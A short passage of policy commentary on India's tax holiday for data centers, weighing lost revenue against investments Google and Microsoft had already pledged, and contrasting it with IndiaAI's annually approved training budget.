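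The cost depends on what the companies would have done without the tax holiday. If a company would have built in Malaysia instead, India loses no tax by exempting it, and gains the construction work and the tax on the local operator. But Google and Microsoft had pledged $32.5 billion between them before the budget came out. Unless they were counting on a tax break, India may be giving up tax revenue from data centers that would have been built there anyway.

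IndiaAI has to request its training money every year, and the finance ministry cuts the budget when the money goes unspent. The tax holiday, by contrast, needs no annual vote, and its cost can grow with the companies' profits for two decades.
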